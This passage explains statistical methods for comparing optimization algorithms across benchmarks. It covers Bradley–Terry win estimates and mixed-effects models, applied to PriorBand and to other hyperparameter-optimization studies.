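For a complete table, this simple model ranks the solvers by mean score, which gives C, B, A in the running example. The fitted noise has a standard deviation of more than five points on every dataset, though the solvers are within two points of each other on six of the seven. If we treat C's lead over B as normally distributed, with the observed mean of 2.0 points and standard deviation of 7.9, C has a 60% chance of beating B on a new dataset. But C beat B on only one of the seven datasets, and the Bradley–Terry estimate is 26%. A model of scores can therefore badly misestimate the chance of winning when one dataset is very different from the others.

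Geburek, Mallik and colleagues (2024), in *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking*, applied mixed-effects models to hyperparameter optimization, the automatic search for good training settings. They reanalyzed an experiment with more than 30 benchmarks and 50 seeds that compared PriorBand with older methods. PriorBand uses an expert's guess about which settings will work well, and the experiment included good and bad guesses. The original study had averaged the methods' ranks across benchmarks.

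Geburek and colleagues decide whether an effect belongs in the model by fitting the model with and without it and testing whether the data are significantly more probable with it. They first checked that a simple model gave the same result for the three methods as the Friedman test. They then found that the seed explained none of the methods' results and that every benchmark separated the methods. To check the seed test itself, they made up data in which one of three algorithms depended on the seed, and the test identified that algorithm.

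They next asked whether the gap between PriorBand and its predecessor, HyperBand, changed with the quality of the guess on each benchmark. It did on most, but on two benchmarks the quality of the guess made no significant difference. The "bad" guesses there had two peaks, one of them about as good as the good guess, so these benchmarks did not compare good guesses with bad ones as labeled. The average ranks did not show this. The original study had plotted the distributions of its guesses, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem without a mixed-effects model, but the model checks every benchmark in the same way.

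Mixed-effects models also handle repeated runs that are not independent. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) evaluated the result of each optimization experiment in 50 runs and included an effect for the optimization seed, because runs that share a seed tend to be similar. It then removed every point more than two standard deviations from the model's prediction. This rule would remove about 5% of the points even from perfectly normal data, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. It can also remove large, real differences that a model of scores is meant to keep.

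These models still need scores on a common scale, so *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) rescales its results on each benchmark before fitting the model.

Geburek and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models as a supplement to existing methods. The models can be much slower to fit, and complex ones may show differences that are not real. They are also easy to modify, so an inexperienced user can misuse them. Geburek and colleagues advise researchers to keep the formulas basic, test each added effect, and publish every detail of the model.
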